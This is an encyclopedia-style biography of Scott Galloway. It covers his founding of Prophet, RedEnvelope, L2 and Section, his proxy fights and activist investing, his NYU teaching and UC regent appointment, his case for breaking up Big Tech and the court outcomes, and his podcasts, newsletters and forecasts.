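# Scott Galloway: entrepreneur, NYU Stern marketing professor and technology commentator

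## Which companies did Galloway found, and what became of them?

Scott Galloway (born 1964) is an American entrepreneur, author and podcast host who has taught marketing at New York University's Stern School of Business since 2002. Most of his audience knows him through *The Four*, his 2017 book on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, or through the newsletter and podcasts of his company, Prof G Media. He had founded several companies before producing any of these, and his authority as a business commentator comes partly from that experience.

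Galloway took a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1987 and spent the next two years in New York as a fixed-income (bond) analyst at Morgan Stanley. In 1992 he earned an MBA at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business. These dates come from a CV he posted at Stern in about 2011, which also briefly describes the companies he had founded by then. Much of that description is accurate, but where it differs from filings and press reports, it is nearly always more flattering.

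### Prophet

Galloway founded Prophet in San Francisco in 1992 with Ian Chaplin, a fellow Haas graduate. It started in market research, hiring graduate students on contract, and grew into a brand consultancy. Brand consultancies advise companies on what their names should mean to customers. They typically survey a client's customers, compare the client with its rivals, and recommend which customers to pursue, what to promise them and which products should carry which name. Prophet's pitch was that a brand is an asset that a company can build up or run down.

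Prophet's revenue grew an average of 60% a year with net margins of at least 20%, according to the CV. The firm was private and published no accounts to check these figures against. According to the *Proxy Statement* that Galloway, Chaplin and colleagues filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004, Prophet under Galloway had 80 professionals in five offices, and its clients included Levi Strauss, Williams-Sonoma and The Gap. He was chief executive until January 2000 and chairman until 2002, when, according to the CV, he sold the firm to Dentsu, Japan's largest advertising agency.

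Prophet is an independent company again, with at least 500 employees, and Michael Dunn, who became its president in 1998, still runs it. It is unclear when and on what terms Prophet left Dentsu, or how much Dentsu had paid for it.

Galloway moved to New York in 2000 to found Brand Farm, an incubator that set up and financed online retailers. The dot-com crash began that spring. He was Brand Farm's chief executive and chairman for two years, until January 2002, though the CV does not mention the company. He started teaching at Stern that September.

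### RedEnvelope

While still running Prophet, Galloway helped start an online gift shop, and he stayed involved with it on and off until 2008. It opened in 1997 and soon took the name 911gifts.com. Its selling point was next-morning delivery for orders placed by midnight. In autumn 1999 it became RedEnvelope, a more expensive-looking shop named after the Asian custom of giving gifts in red envelopes.

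Sources disagree about who founded Red Envelope. Mills (1999), in *Red Envelope Tailors Upscale Gift Giving for Corporate Market*, named Pete Baltaxe, a former product marketing director at America Online, as the founder, and described Galloway and Chaplin as two friends who joined him in putting up $1.5 million of seed money. An undated case study, InformIT's *e-Retail Case Study 2*, calls the company the "brainchild" of Galloway and Chaplin, and the 2004 filing says that the two of them founded it with their own capital. Mills was writing closest to the events and gave Baltaxe's address as the company's contact, so the company itself probably described him as the founder at the time. But Galloway was chairman of the board from September 1997, a larger role than a passive investor would usually have. Galloway and Chaplin may have supplied the idea and part of the money while Baltaxe ran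 the company. That would fit all three accounts, though none of them says so.

Henry Wilder, a venture capitalist, led a $2.3 million funding round in March 1999, and the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $21 million that September. Annual revenue grew from $8.0 million in fiscal 2000 to $79.3 million in fiscal 2004. The company went public in September 2003 at $14 a share. The CV calls this the only retail IPO of 2003, but a table in Galloway's own 2004 filing lists the December 2003 IPO of Provide Commerce, an online flower seller that the filing treats as a fellow online retailer.

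RedEnvelope's first Christmas after going public went badly. In August 2003 it had dropped the outside contractor that packed and shipped its orders and taken the job in-house, just before a season that brought in about 45% of its yearly revenue. Orders went out late or wrong, and popular items ran short. When the company disclosed the damage in January 2004, its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. By 26 July they were at $7.21.

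Galloway was a director throughout this period. (He had left the board in 2000 and returned in 2002, a gap that the CV closes up.) What he started that summer was a proxy fight, a contest in which dissident shareholders ask the others for their votes, usually in order to replace directors. The name comes from the card, or proxy, with which a shareholder authorises someone else to vote. As he and his allies told it in their filing, the fight went like this:

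- Galloway criticised the management and strategy at board meetings. The board then formed its 2004 nominating committee, which proposes directors for election, without him.
- On 12 July 2004 his investor group published a letter in which he asked the chairman, Michael Moritz of Sequoia, for a meeting. Moritz called a special board meeting by telephone for the next morning.
- At that meeting Galloway proposed a new nominating committee and a second committee to assess the management. The board refused. It chose instead to shrink from seven seats to six and to renominate every sitting director except him.
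- On 14 July he gave notice of a rival slate of eight candidates, himself included, and of a proposal to fix the board at eight seats.

The dissidents based their case against the board on the share price, which had halved, and on revenue growth, which had slowed from 25.6% in fiscal 2003 to 13.2% in fiscal 2004. The share price is strong evidence, since an index of retail shares rose 16% over roughly the same months. The growth figures are weaker evidence. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, and The Gap, one of the healthy retailers used for comparison in the filing, had grown by only 9.7%. The dissidents also complained that none of the outside directors had run a specialty retailer. Their own slate included a former marketing chief of The Gap and a founder of several catalogue businesses. If they won, Martin McClanan, RedEnvelope's chief executive from 2000 to 2002, would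 take over from Alison May until they found a permanent replacement. He would test physical shops, look for acquisitions, and tie managers' pay to profit.

Galloway paid the whole cost of the campaign, which he expected to reach about $275,000, and reserved the right to seek reimbursement from the company if his side won. Galloway, Chaplin and colleagues (2004) used the campaign's website to post his letter to RedEnvelope's employees, in which he accepted some of the blame as a board member and explained that an "inordinate portion" of his net worth was in the stock. Wilder, the early investor, backed him with about 3% of the shares.

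Most of the record of the board's arguments comes from its opponents. In *Help Put RedEnvelope Back on Track* (2004), a letter sent to shareholders a week before the vote, the dissident group Concerned Shareholders of RedEnvelope quoted the board's claims to rebut them. Moritz and the company said that the nominating process had been thorough, that McClanan had lost money when he ran the business, and that Galloway was trying to "hijack the nomination process" and dictate strategy. The dissidents replied that McClanan's losses were the planned costs of a start-up, and that Moritz had sat on the boards of eToys and Webvan, two of the costliest failures of the dot-com years.

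The contest also raised a question about self-dealing. RedEnvelope had bought a $2 million software system from MultiMedia Live, a company that Sequoia had also funded. alarm:clock's *RedEnvelope Dissidents get the Heisman* (2004), a blog post on the vote, answered "yes and no" to whether this was a conflict of interest. It argued that venture firms routinely steer their companies towards one another, but that the chairman of a listed company should be more careful. Galloway did not press the point in his letter to employees, writing that he knew of no illegal or unethical conduct by the management.

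The nearest thing to a neutral verdict came from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote. It favoured a bigger board and backed two of the dissident candidates, the former Gap executive Amy Schoening and the catalogue founder Robert Perkowitz, but not Galloway. In Concerned Shareholders of RedEnvelope's *Concerned Shareholders Correct RedEnvelope's (REDE) Distortion of ISS Recommendation* (2004), the dissidents accused the company of misrepresenting this advice as support for its own slate. Their complaint looks fair, because ISS had told its clients to use the dissidents' voting card. But ISS wanted two new directors to join the existing ones, which fell far short of the change of control Galloway sought.

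Galloway lost on 27 August 2004, when shareholders elected all six company-backed nominees and rejected the two extra seats, according to *Board Elected at Red Envelope Annual Meeting* in the trade magazine Multichannel Merchant. One of the six was Michael Dunn, the president of Prophet, which Galloway had founded.

Galloway kept buying shares. In an August 2005 *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*, he reported that his investment firm, Firebrand Partners, held 1,072,600 RedEnvelope shares and that he personally held another 231,878, together roughly 15% of the company based on the previous year's share count. Moritz decided not to stand again as chairman, and VentureBeat heard that the decision was voluntary. Galloway told the site that his goal had been to "reconfigure the board" and that this had now happened. He also said he wanted the chief executive to go. May resigned in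 January 2006, after a Christmas quarter in which sales rose 11%, less than she had hoped, according to Multichannel Merchant's *RedEnvelope Chief Executive Resigns*. Galloway rejoined the board that year.

Within about eighteen months of losing the vote, Galloway had most of what he had asked for: a different chairman, a different chief executive and his own seat back. The business did not recover. In the year to April 2006 sales reached $113.2 million, but the net loss grew to $5.6 million and the company hired a bank to look for a buyer, according to Multichannel Merchant's *RedEnvelope Exploring "Strategic Alternatives"*. A year later RedEnvelope's chairman, John Pound, blamed an unfocused message, a tired range of products and too little effort to win new customers, in remarks reprinted by the retail blog MineThatData. The 2004 dissidents had promised to fix both merchandising and customer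 acquisition. A single director has limited influence, and the trouble may have started before Galloway returned, but the episode gives little support to the idea that his plan would have saved the company.

Pound, by then also chief executive, resigned on 30 March 2008, and Wells Fargo withdrew RedEnvelope's credit line, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Is This the End for Red Envelope?*. On 17 April the company filed for Chapter 11, the form of US bankruptcy that lets a company keep trading while it reorganises or sells itself. It owed creditors $8.76 million, including $1.56 million to the delivery company UPS and more than half a million dollars to Google. The first bidder, Creative Catalogs, offered $5.7 million and agreed to take on some of the debts. Provide Commerce, the flower seller whose flotation is missing from the CV, made a higher bid and bought the company at a court-supervised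 auction on 27 May, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Red Envelope Sold to Provide Commerce*. Neither side disclosed the price.

The *Asset Purchase Agreement* (2008) between RedEnvelope and Creative Catalogs is dated 17 April, the day RedEnvelope filed for bankruptcy, and a court supervised the sale. Galloway's CV lists the company only as "sold in March 2008", which gives the wrong month and omits the court's role.

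### Firebrand, Gateway and the New York Times Company

By then Galloway was also an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake in a company to change its management or strategy. RedEnvelope had been an unusual target because he had helped build it. With Firebrand, he turned to companies where he had no history.

Gateway, a personal computer maker, came first. A group led by Firebrand bought about 10.7% of its shares, and in December 2006 Gateway gave Galloway a board seat under an agreement to avoid a proxy contest, according to socalTECH's *Gateway Expands Board of Directors* (2006). The Taiwanese computer maker Acer bought Gateway the following year.

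The New York Times Company was a much harder target because the Ochs-Sulzberger family owns the Class B shares, which elect most of the board. An outsider could buy every Class A share, the class traded on the stock exchange, and still not control the company. Firebrand and Harbinger Capital, a hedge fund, joined forces and raised their combined stake from 4.9% in January 2008 to 19.9% in February.

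Galloway wanted the company to adapt to digital media faster, and faulted the board for failing to inspire the "bold action" that the times required. He put up four candidates for the April election. The company settled in March, according to MediaPost's *Knockdown*. It added one Class A seat, making five, and one Class B seat, making ten. Galloway and James Kohlberg, a Harbinger nominee, could stand for the board, and in return the investors dropped their other two candidates. As at Gateway, the threat of a vote was enough to win seats. The two directors could argue for a change of strategy, but they had little power to force one on a board of fifteen.

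Galloway's campaign ended without a visible win. In May 2009 he tried to sell Firebrand's stake to the media mogul David Geffen and to Google co-founder Larry Page. Harbinger began selling in the market, and by November its holding was down to 14.6%. Galloway then left the board, and MediaPost expected a member of the controlling family to replace him. The family had outlasted an earlier critic, a Morgan Stanley fund manager who had campaigned against the two-class share structure a few years before and whose firm ended up selling its shares.

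### L2

Galloway's next company, L2, was his clearest success. He founded it in New York in 2010 as a research firm for prestige brands, the trade's term for makers of products such as luxury goods and cosmetics. Its main product, the Digital IQ Index, ranked brands by their websites and online sales, mobile presence, social media and digital marketing. By about 2011 the index covered more than 700 brands.

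A marketing director could see from the index how the brand compared with named competitors, and in which of those areas it was behind. L2 sold its research by annual subscription, ran more than 20 events a year, and advised companies such as LVMH, Chanel and Four Seasons on digital strategy. The index presumably also served as advertising, since a brand with a poor score had a reason to pay for help. L2 was therefore grading companies from which it hoped to earn money, a conflict of interest also found in credit ratings and university league tables.

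L2 raised $16.5 million of venture capital in about 2014 and had around 150 staff when the research company Gartner agreed to buy it, according to Daily Research News. Galloway was chairman by then, and Ken Allard was chief executive. The price is usually given as $155 million, which matches the total of two sums in Gartner's quarterly accounts. Gartner paid $134.2 million in cash for all of L2's shares on 9 March 2017, and it could owe up to $20.8 million more if several key employees met certain employment conditions. It booked the second sum as pay, spread over about three years, so L2's owners received $134.2 million for the company itself. Galloway's share of that is not public.

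About $110 million of the price was goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. L2 had little equipment or property, and Gartner was paying mostly for what it expected to make of the business. The purchase was small for Gartner, which spent $3.5 billion on another research company, CEB, a month later.

### Section

By most accounts, Galloway founded the online school Section, originally called Section4, in 2019, two years after the sale, but *Section*, a page by Activant Capital, one of the school's investors, gives 2018. The school offered working professionals short courses in strategy and marketing, called sprints, some of which Galloway taught. In March 2021 it raised $30 million in a round led by the venture firm General Catalyst, bringing its total funding to about $37 million. Activant's page also describes Galloway as one of the firm's senior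 advisers.

The company has since changed what it sells. In September 2023 Section announced a curriculum on artificial intelligence and an AI teaching assistant, Prof AI, which debuted in Galloway's business strategy course. The chief executive, Greg Shove, said at the time that the workforce was dividing into people who could harness AI and people who could not. An earlier version of the company's website, *Everyone can be an AI expert*, offered to help both individuals and companies harness AI. The present version, *We help workforces get value from AI*, offers large employers software, training and advice for getting their staff to use AI at work.

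Shove has known Galloway since at least 2004, when Shove was one of the eight candidates on the losing slate at RedEnvelope. Section's chief operating officer, Taylor Malmsheimer, came from L2. The company's site lists Galloway as founder and a regular keynote speaker at its conferences, with no executive title. It names the outside investors but gives nobody's shareholding, so it is unclear how much of Section he still owns.

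## What does he teach, and why did he call for breaking up the large technology companies?

Galloway kept his teaching post at NYU Stern while running Firebrand, L2 and Section. His CV from about 2011 gives his title as clinical professor of marketing. Clinical professors are hired for their professional experience and teaching, usually outside the tenure track, the route to a permanent job that depends largely on published research.

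His title today is usually given as simply "Professor of Marketing", the wording on an undated NYU Stern faculty page. That page still lists L2 as his current firm, so it is weak evidence of what he does now. In July 2026 the Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom announces appointments 7.22.2026* (2026), described him as having served on the Stern faculty since 2002. He therefore seems to still hold the post, but it is unclear whether he taught a course this year.

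### The courses

Galloway has mainly taught brand strategy and digital marketing, both to second-year MBA students. He had sold brand strategy to clients at Prophet, and according to the CV, his course on it was the marketing department's largest elective. Appleyard (2021), in *Scott Galloway*, a New Statesman profile, reported that the class had 160 students before the pandemic, the room's capacity, and 280 once it moved to Zoom. Each student paid $7,000 for twelve evenings, or $1.96 million in total for the class of 280. Galloway said he received 2% of that, about $39,000, and joked that the university was an agent taking a 98% commission.

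Unlike most tenured colleagues, Galloway lists no journal articles on his CV, so it shows no research that has gone through peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper's data and methods and can demand changes or reject it. He lists the Digital IQ Index, which L2 sold to the kind of companies the index ranked, and writes that media and industry have cited his research on technology platforms. This doesn't make his claims wrong, and he may know more about how brands compete than many people who publish on the subject. But his professorship is in marketing, and it doesn't guarantee that a specialist has checked his arguments about taxes, jobs or competition law.

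### Universities as luxury brands

Galloway's criticism of higher education comes directly from his teaching on luxury. A handbag maker can keep its prices and prestige high by supplying fewer bags than people want to buy. He argues that selective universities do the same by limiting places while applications rise, then treating a low admission rate as a mark of quality.

His favourite evidence is his own case. He said on a New York Times podcast that when he entered UCLA in 1982, it admitted 74% of applicants and charged $1,200 a year. A student columnist repeated those figures in the Daily Bruin's *Podcaster Scott Galloway, the newest UC regent, will make the changes* (2026). UCLA now admits about 9% of applicants. Galloway graduated with a grade average of 2.27 out of 4 and still got into Berkeley's business school. He has also written that the education is much the same as before, so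 higher tuition has sharply cut the return on it.

Tuition has risen, though by less than his supporters sometimes claim. The same column puts the increase at the University of California (UC) at roughly 500% over 40 years after inflation. Starting from Galloway's $1,200, that would make tuition about $25,000 today. Californians who entered in 2025 paid about $15,000, a rise of around 270% after inflation.

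The luxury comparison fits the richest private universities much better than it fits UC. UC has roughly doubled its enrolment since the early 1980s, to nearly 300,000 students, which a luxury brand would not do. UCLA's admission rate fell mainly because more than 140,000 people a year now apply to enter as freshmen, many of whom also apply to a long list of other colleges. Tuition rose partly because the state cut its funding per student, and grants cover full tuition for more than half of UC's Californian undergraduates. Harvard's entering class, by contrast, is not much larger than it was forty years ago, while its endowment has grown to more than $50 billion.

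Galloway has supported his view with donations. In 2017, the year Gartner bought L2, he gave $4.4 million to Haas for fellowships for students from immigrant families, and announced gifts to UCLA and NYU. In 2024 he gave $12 million to the extension divisions of UCLA and UC Berkeley, which teach people outside the ordinary degree programmes, to prepare non-traditional students for careers. The 2024 gift fits his argument more closely because it pays for places for people whom selective admissions leave out.

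On 22 July 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him to the UC Board of Regents, which governs the system's ten universities and sets tuition and admissions policy. The post is unpaid and requires confirmation by the state senate. According to the Daily Bruin's *Gov. Gavin Newsom appoints podcaster Scott Galloway to UC Board of Regents* (2026), he cannot serve until the senate confirms him. But the University of California Board of Regents' *Regent Scott Galloway* already lists him as a regent, with a term that runs to 1 March 2038. The two accounts are probably compatible, because California generally lets a governor's appointees sit for up to a year while the senate decides. It is unclear whether the senate has voted.

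He will have one vote on a board of 26, and the board's recent decisions on price conflict with his views. Last year it voted to keep a system in which each new class pays more than the one before, with each class's rate fixed for up to six years. He has also criticised diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and wants colleges to favour poorer applicants instead of considering race. That would change less at UC than elsewhere, because California has barred its public universities from using race in admissions since the 1990s.

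### *The Four*

Galloway's first book, *The Four* (2017), applies the same marketer's eye to Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. He starts from the customer, and asks which instinct each company satisfies:

- Google serves the brain. People bring it questions they would not ask a friend or a priest, and Galloway compares it to a god.
- Facebook serves the heart, meaning the need for love and connection.
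- Amazon serves the gut, the hunter-gatherer's urge to collect as much as possible for the least effort.
- Apple serves the genitals. An expensive phone signals wealth and taste, and so makes its owner more attractive.

The scheme is memorable but almost impossible to test, since nearly any popular product can be matched to an organ. It also can't explain why Google won and Yahoo lost, when both answered questions. Galloway explains that with a second list, of eight qualities he thinks a company needs to be worth a trillion dollars: a distinctive product, access to cheap capital, global reach, likability, control over how customers buy, skill with data and artificial intelligence, a name that helps its employees' careers, and a location near good universities.

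Galloway attributes Amazon's success mainly to cheap capital. Investors believed Jeff Bezos's story about the future and accepted years of thin profits, so Amazon could spend on warehouses and fast delivery while its rivals had to show earnings every quarter. This is a better explanation than his claim that Amazon appeals to the gut, and he had himself run an online shop, RedEnvelope, whose investors were less patient.

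The harms he names include lost jobs, avoided taxes, false news on Facebook and the weakening of the press. In *The Worm Has Turned*, a newsletter published that September, Galloway (2017) partly blamed media companies for the weakening of the press. He wrote that they had let the platforms "crawl, parse, and resell" their work, which moved wealth from the people who made the work to the companies that distributed it. He had a stake in that argument because he had pressed the New York Times Company, when he was on its board, to stop giving its articles to Google's search engine.

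### The case for a breakup

Axios' *The case for breaking up Big Tech* (2018) reports that Galloway began the book as a love letter to the companies. By January 2018, when he spoke at a conference in Munich, he was "100 percent convinced" that it was time to break them up. He added that they were his clients, "at least for another hour". A breakup uses competition law to force a company to split into separate firms. He also thought that chief executives should divide their companies themselves before a regulator did it badly, according to a WIRED article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Scott Galloway highlights the benefits of splitting up large tech firms* (2018).

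Galloway presents breaking up the large technology companies as a defence of capitalism. In a late 2017 talk, quoted by Domain Mondo (2018), he explained why they should be split: "Because we're capitalists." He set out the full argument in a long essay for Esquire in February 2018. Its several premises do not all support the same conclusion.

**Size.** Galloway wrote in the essay that the four companies were together worth as much as France's gross domestic product, a comparison InsideHook highlighted. The two measure different things, because a company's market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. In 2021 he told Appleyard that seven companies made up 51% of the value of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, but the top seven's true share was then about a quarter. American law allows a company to be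 big but forbids it to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals.

Galloway pointed out that the four companies, and Facebook especially, paid far less of their income in corporate tax than the average company in the S&P 500. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Esquire Op-Ed*, a sceptical report on the essay, replied that other companies, such as General Electric, had faced the same accusation. A more basic problem is that a breakup would not change the tax code, so Facebook and a separate Instagram could use the same deductions as before. Galloway expects smaller companies to pay more, but changing tax law would address low taxes more directly.

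**Jobs.** Galloway wrote of job destruction that "we've never seen companies quite this good at it." His remedy was again mainly higher taxes, to pay for retraining and social services, and he warned against making lost jobs the only reason to intervene. The evidence of job destruction is mixed. Amazon's workforce grew from about 566,000 at the end of 2017 to more than 1.5 million, but that figure leaves out jobs lost at the retailers it outcompeted.

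Galloway argued that the four companies made it nearly impossible for mid-sized companies to grow. He called them "(un)natural monopolies". A natural monopoly exists where one firm can supply a market more cheaply than several could, as with water pipes, and he meant that this justification didn't apply to the four companies. This is the most important of his four premises because it is the only one that competition law directly addresses.

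In 2021 he told Appleyard that a breakup would benefit shareholders, employees, the tax authorities and the wider economy, and that the only loser over the medium and long term would be the chief executive. He did not list customers among those who would gain, though he said elsewhere in the interview that they would still have Instagram and the iPhone.

### The critics

Most of the critics begin with customers. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered the Esquire essay within days and called its case "not strong". His *Break up Big Tech* raises two broader objections, that the dominance of these firms might not last and that people who wanted to split them had neglected to say how it would work. The second objection is stronger against Galloway for some companies than for others. Instagram, WhatsApp and Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon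 Web Services (AWS), are fairly easy to imagine as separate firms. It is much less obvious how anyone would divide Apple, which designs its phones and software to work together.

Michael Strain, an economist at the same institute, argued in testimony to Congress that attention to size distracts regulators from consumers, who had gained a lot from free search and email and from Amazon's low prices (Strain, 2018). He was not replying to Galloway, but his argument bears on the premise about size. Though free services are a real benefit, a monopolist can still do harm by letting quality slip, collecting more data or overcharging advertisers, none of which shows up in the price of a search.

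Galloway also has critics among supporters of tougher enforcement. The economics writer Noah Smith long favoured stronger competition policy because he thought market power was making the American economy less efficient and more unequal. In Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, he recalled warning even then that the large technology companies were a bad target. He added that a theory that could explain many trends at once still needed evidence for each step. Galloway's argument connects four companies to the decline of the middle class but offers little evidence for the steps between.

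History is also a doubtful guide. The usual precedents for a breakup are Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court split in 1911, and AT&T, which gave up its local telephone networks in 1984. An article in The Dispatch argued that Standard Oil's monopoly rested largely on collusion, so splitting it did consumers little harm, whereas technology companies are more integrated. For example, if Google had to sell its Chrome browser, users might lose passwords and bookmarks synced across their devices. That seems a modest drawback compared with the benefit of more competition in search, but Galloway doesn't mention it when he lists the winners from a breakup.

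### What the courts decided

The US government eventually sued all four companies. By the end of 2025 the cases stood like this:

| Company | Ruling | Breakup? |
|---|---|---|
| Google (search) | August 2024: Google illegally kept a monopoly | The judge refused in September 2025 to order the sale of Chrome |
| Google (advertising technology) | April 2025: Google illegally monopolised two markets | The judge had yet to choose a remedy |
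| Meta | November 2025: the government failed to prove a current monopoly | No |
| Amazon | None; trial due in February 2027 | Undecided |
| Apple | June 2025: the judge let the case go ahead | Undecided |

The Google search case is the best support for Galloway's argument. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had protected its position by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine, spending more than $26 billion in 2021. Galloway had described this kind of blocked competition, but Google achieved it through contracts, which have little to do with the brain or any of his eight qualities. Mehta chose milder remedies than a breakup, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals.

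The government lost its case against Meta, in which it sought to make the company give up Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. He was judging the market as it stood in 2025, so the ruling leaves open whether Galloway was right about Facebook in 2018. Still, it supports Pethokoukis's warning that dominance might not last. Despite new rivals, the four companies were together worth more than four times as much by the end of 2025 as when Galloway compared them with France.

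He had also expected the companies to act before the courts did. In early 2021 he predicted to Appleyard that a newly independent AWS would be the most valuable company in the world in 2025. By their next conversation, after Bezos chose the head of AWS to run Amazon, he had grown doubtful. Amazon still owned AWS at the start of 2026.

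## What has he built as a writer and podcaster, and what do his later books argue?

Galloway usually makes his forecasts in his newsletter or on a podcast, where they reach far more people than his classes do. Prof G Media publishes the newsletter and most of the podcasts. The main exception is *Pivot*, which he hosts with the technology journalist Kara Swisher.

| Outlet | Began | Owner or distributor | Income |
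|---|---|---|---|
| No Mercy / No Malice (weekly newsletter) | By 2017 | Prof G Media, on Substack since 2026 | Free issues, plus a paid membership |
| *Pivot* (twice a week) | 2018 | Joint venture of Galloway, Swisher and Vox Media | Advertising and live shows |
| *The Prof G Pod* | 2020 | Prof G Media; Vox Media distributes it | Advertising and the paid membership |
| *Prof G Markets* | 2024, as a separate show | Prof G Media; Vox Media distributes it | Advertising and the paid membership |
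| CNN+ show | 2022 | CNN | Subscriptions to the service |
| Pivot Post (weekly newsletter) | November 2026 | *Pivot*, using the newsletter platform Beehiiv | Free to readers |

Galloway's CNN+ show ended in April 2022, when CNN's new owner closed the streaming service about a month after its launch.

The Prof G podcasts have lasted, and Galloway now shares the hosting with others. Ed Elson, who started as his research analyst, co-hosts *Prof G Markets* and told Semafor that the aim was a finance podcast "that isn't boring". Jessica Tarlov, a political strategist, joins Galloway on *Raging Moderates*, while Alice Han and James Kynge present *China Decode* without him. Members of the paid tier, Prof G+, get ad-free shows and the full newsletter archive. In *About Us*, Galloway puts Prof G Media's following at 325,000 people but doesn't say how many of them pay.

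### What *Pivot* earns

When Galloway and his *Pivot* co-host, Kara Swisher, reached the end of their contract with Vox Media, they had rival offers of about $40 million, guaranteed over four years. Testa and Mullin (2025), in *Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway bet $30 million*, reported that they turned these down and re-signed with Vox Media without a guarantee. Vox Media keeps about 30% of what their podcasts bring in, and the hosts split the rest. The deal covers five shows, according to TheWrap's *Vox Media’s ‘Pivot’ Tour Speaks to Podcast Spinoff Potential*.

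Galloway thought the shows could bring in $100 million over the four years, which would leave the two hosts about $70 million before some costs. That is $30 million more than the guaranteed offers, which explains the headline. The shows need to bring in only about $57 million to match those offers.

Galloway estimated that *Pivot* alone would be a $15 million to $20 million business in 2026, with a staff of five. Sloan (2026) quoted him in *Kara Swisher took Silicon Valley by force*, an Associated Press profile published that June. The $20 million figure that has circulated since then is the top of his estimate for *Pivot*, not Swisher's income or Prof G Media's revenue. Fortune's reprint of the profile, *'Podcasts are the NBA'* (2026), gave only the higher number in its summary line. If the 2025 terms apply, the hosts would share $10.5 million to $14 million of the estimated total, before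 costs.

This is a part-owner's forecast, but it is plausible. Vox Media's podcasts generated more than $80 million in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Pivot* would therefore account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the revenue from a network of nearly 50 shows.

The audience is harder to measure. Vox Media claimed in September 2026 that *Pivot* gets 200 million views and downloads a year across audio, video and social media. That figure counts plays rather than people, and a short clip may count as much as a full episode. About 11,000 people went to the show's week-long tour in November 2025, which is a better sign of how many people care about it. Swisher has said that a week of live shows generated roughly $2.5 million (Fischer, 2026, *Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway to launch Pivot Post newsletter*). If she meant that tour, this comes to about $230 per person,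 so the total probably includes sponsorship.

Beehiiv sponsored the 2026 tour and also sends out Pivot Post, in which the hosts answer audience questions every Monday. In July, Lupa Systems (2026), James Murdoch's holding company, completed its purchase of Vox Media's podcast network, along with New York magazine and the news site Vox.

### A newsletter argument: WeWork

Galloway's best-known newsletter is about WeWork, which leased office buildings for years at a time and rented out desks for much shorter periods. On 14 August 2019 the company, led by its co-founder and chief executive Adam Neumann, published its prospectus, the document investors read before a company first sells shares to the public. Mashayekhi (2019), in *Reading WeWork’s S-1 Is Like Staring Into Adam Neumann’s Soul*, picked out its stated mission, "to elevate the world's consciousness".

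Galloway (2019), in *WeWTF*, replied two days later. He began with his own record, scoring the nine firms he had started as three wins, four losses and two ties, which is a good deal franker than his CV. Among jokes about cults and Neumann's looks, he made a serious case:

- **Leases.** WeWork owed $47 billion in long-term rent and expected about $3 billion of revenue that year. In a recession its customers could leave quickly, but it would still owe the rent. He credited this point to James Kohlberg, his former fellow director at the New York Times Company.
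- **Price.** The last private investment had valued WeWork at $47 billion, about 26 times its revenue. Amazon traded at 4 times revenue, and Galloway thought businesses like WeWork were worth between 0.5 and 2 times.
- **SoftBank's protection.** SoftBank, the Japanese group that had invested at that valuation, would get its money back before other shareholders. Ordinary investors would be paying a similar price for a riskier share.
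- **Self-dealing.** Neumann had leased his own buildings to the company, which had also paid $5.9 million for his rights to the "We" trademark.
- **Accounting.** WeWork promoted a profit measure of its own that left out most of the cost of providing the offices.

He concluded that any analyst who endorsed the shares at a valuation above $10 billion was "lying, stupid, or both".

The point about leases is the best of these because it explains how the business could fail. Galloway is less careful with some of the numbers. The multiple of 26 uses revenue from 2018, and with the $3 billion in revenue he gives elsewhere in the post, it would be about 16, which is still very high. He also wrote that Neumann had sold $700 million of stock, but the Wall Street Journal had reported that this sum included loans secured on his shares. But Galloway's own range of multiples implied a value of only $1.5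 billion to $6 billion, so his $10 billion ceiling was generous.

By early September WeWork was considering a valuation of about $20 billion. Galloway told Bloomberg that this still made "no sense", in an interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *In a live interview, Professor Scott Galloway discusses WeWork's valuation* (2019). WeWork postponed the offering in mid-September, Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September, and the company withdrew the offering six days later. SoftBank rescued it in October at a valuation of about $8 billion. WeWork reached the stock market in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, and filed for bankruptcy two years later.

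Galloway was right about the price, and he had warned on *Pivot* as early as January 2019 that WeWork was heading for bad publicity. But other commentators and investors found many of the same problems in the prospectus, so crediting him with stopping the sale would overstate his role.

His follow-up was less careful. In *WeWTF, Part Deux*, Galloway (2019) wrote that he smelled malfeasance and compared Neumann to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who was later convicted of fraud. His evidence included the departure of two senior press officers and Neumann's refusal to take questions at a staff meeting, both of which have innocent explanations. Prosecutors never charged Neumann. The most convincing part is about Brand Farm, Galloway's own dot-com incubator. He wrote that it "made no sense" but investors backed it anyway, and that he shut it down because he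 didn't have the stomach to raise more money.

He described his suspicions about WeWork as "pure speculation" and said he was not a journalist or a forensic accountant. He still does not see himself as a journalist. In June 2026 he said on *Pivot* that he had turned down a role at *60 Minutes*, the CBS news programme, under its new leadership. Patton (2026), in *Scott Galloway Turned Down ‘60 Minutes’ Gig Amid Turmoil*, quoted him as saying he would not join the "unqualified people just cosplaying journalists". Swisher, by contrast, came up through newspapers and calls her work "reported analysis". Galloway seems to regard reporting as a skilled trade that he depends on but does not practise. He is less modest about accountability, and tells readers that his company owns up to its mistakes, "unlike legacy media".

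### How his predictions turned out

Five of his predictions are specific enough to check:

| Prediction | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon will buy Whole Foods | 2017, before the deal | Right. Amazon announced the $13.7 billion purchase that June |
| Tesla's share price will fall steeply | 2019 | Wrong. It rose about 25% that year and more than eightfold in 2020 |
| A regulator will open a formal investigation into WeWork within 60 days | 20 September 2019 | Broadly right. News of federal and New York State inquiries came out in mid-November |
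| SoftBank's Vision Fund will close within 12 months | 20 September 2019 | Wrong. It took heavy losses but survived |
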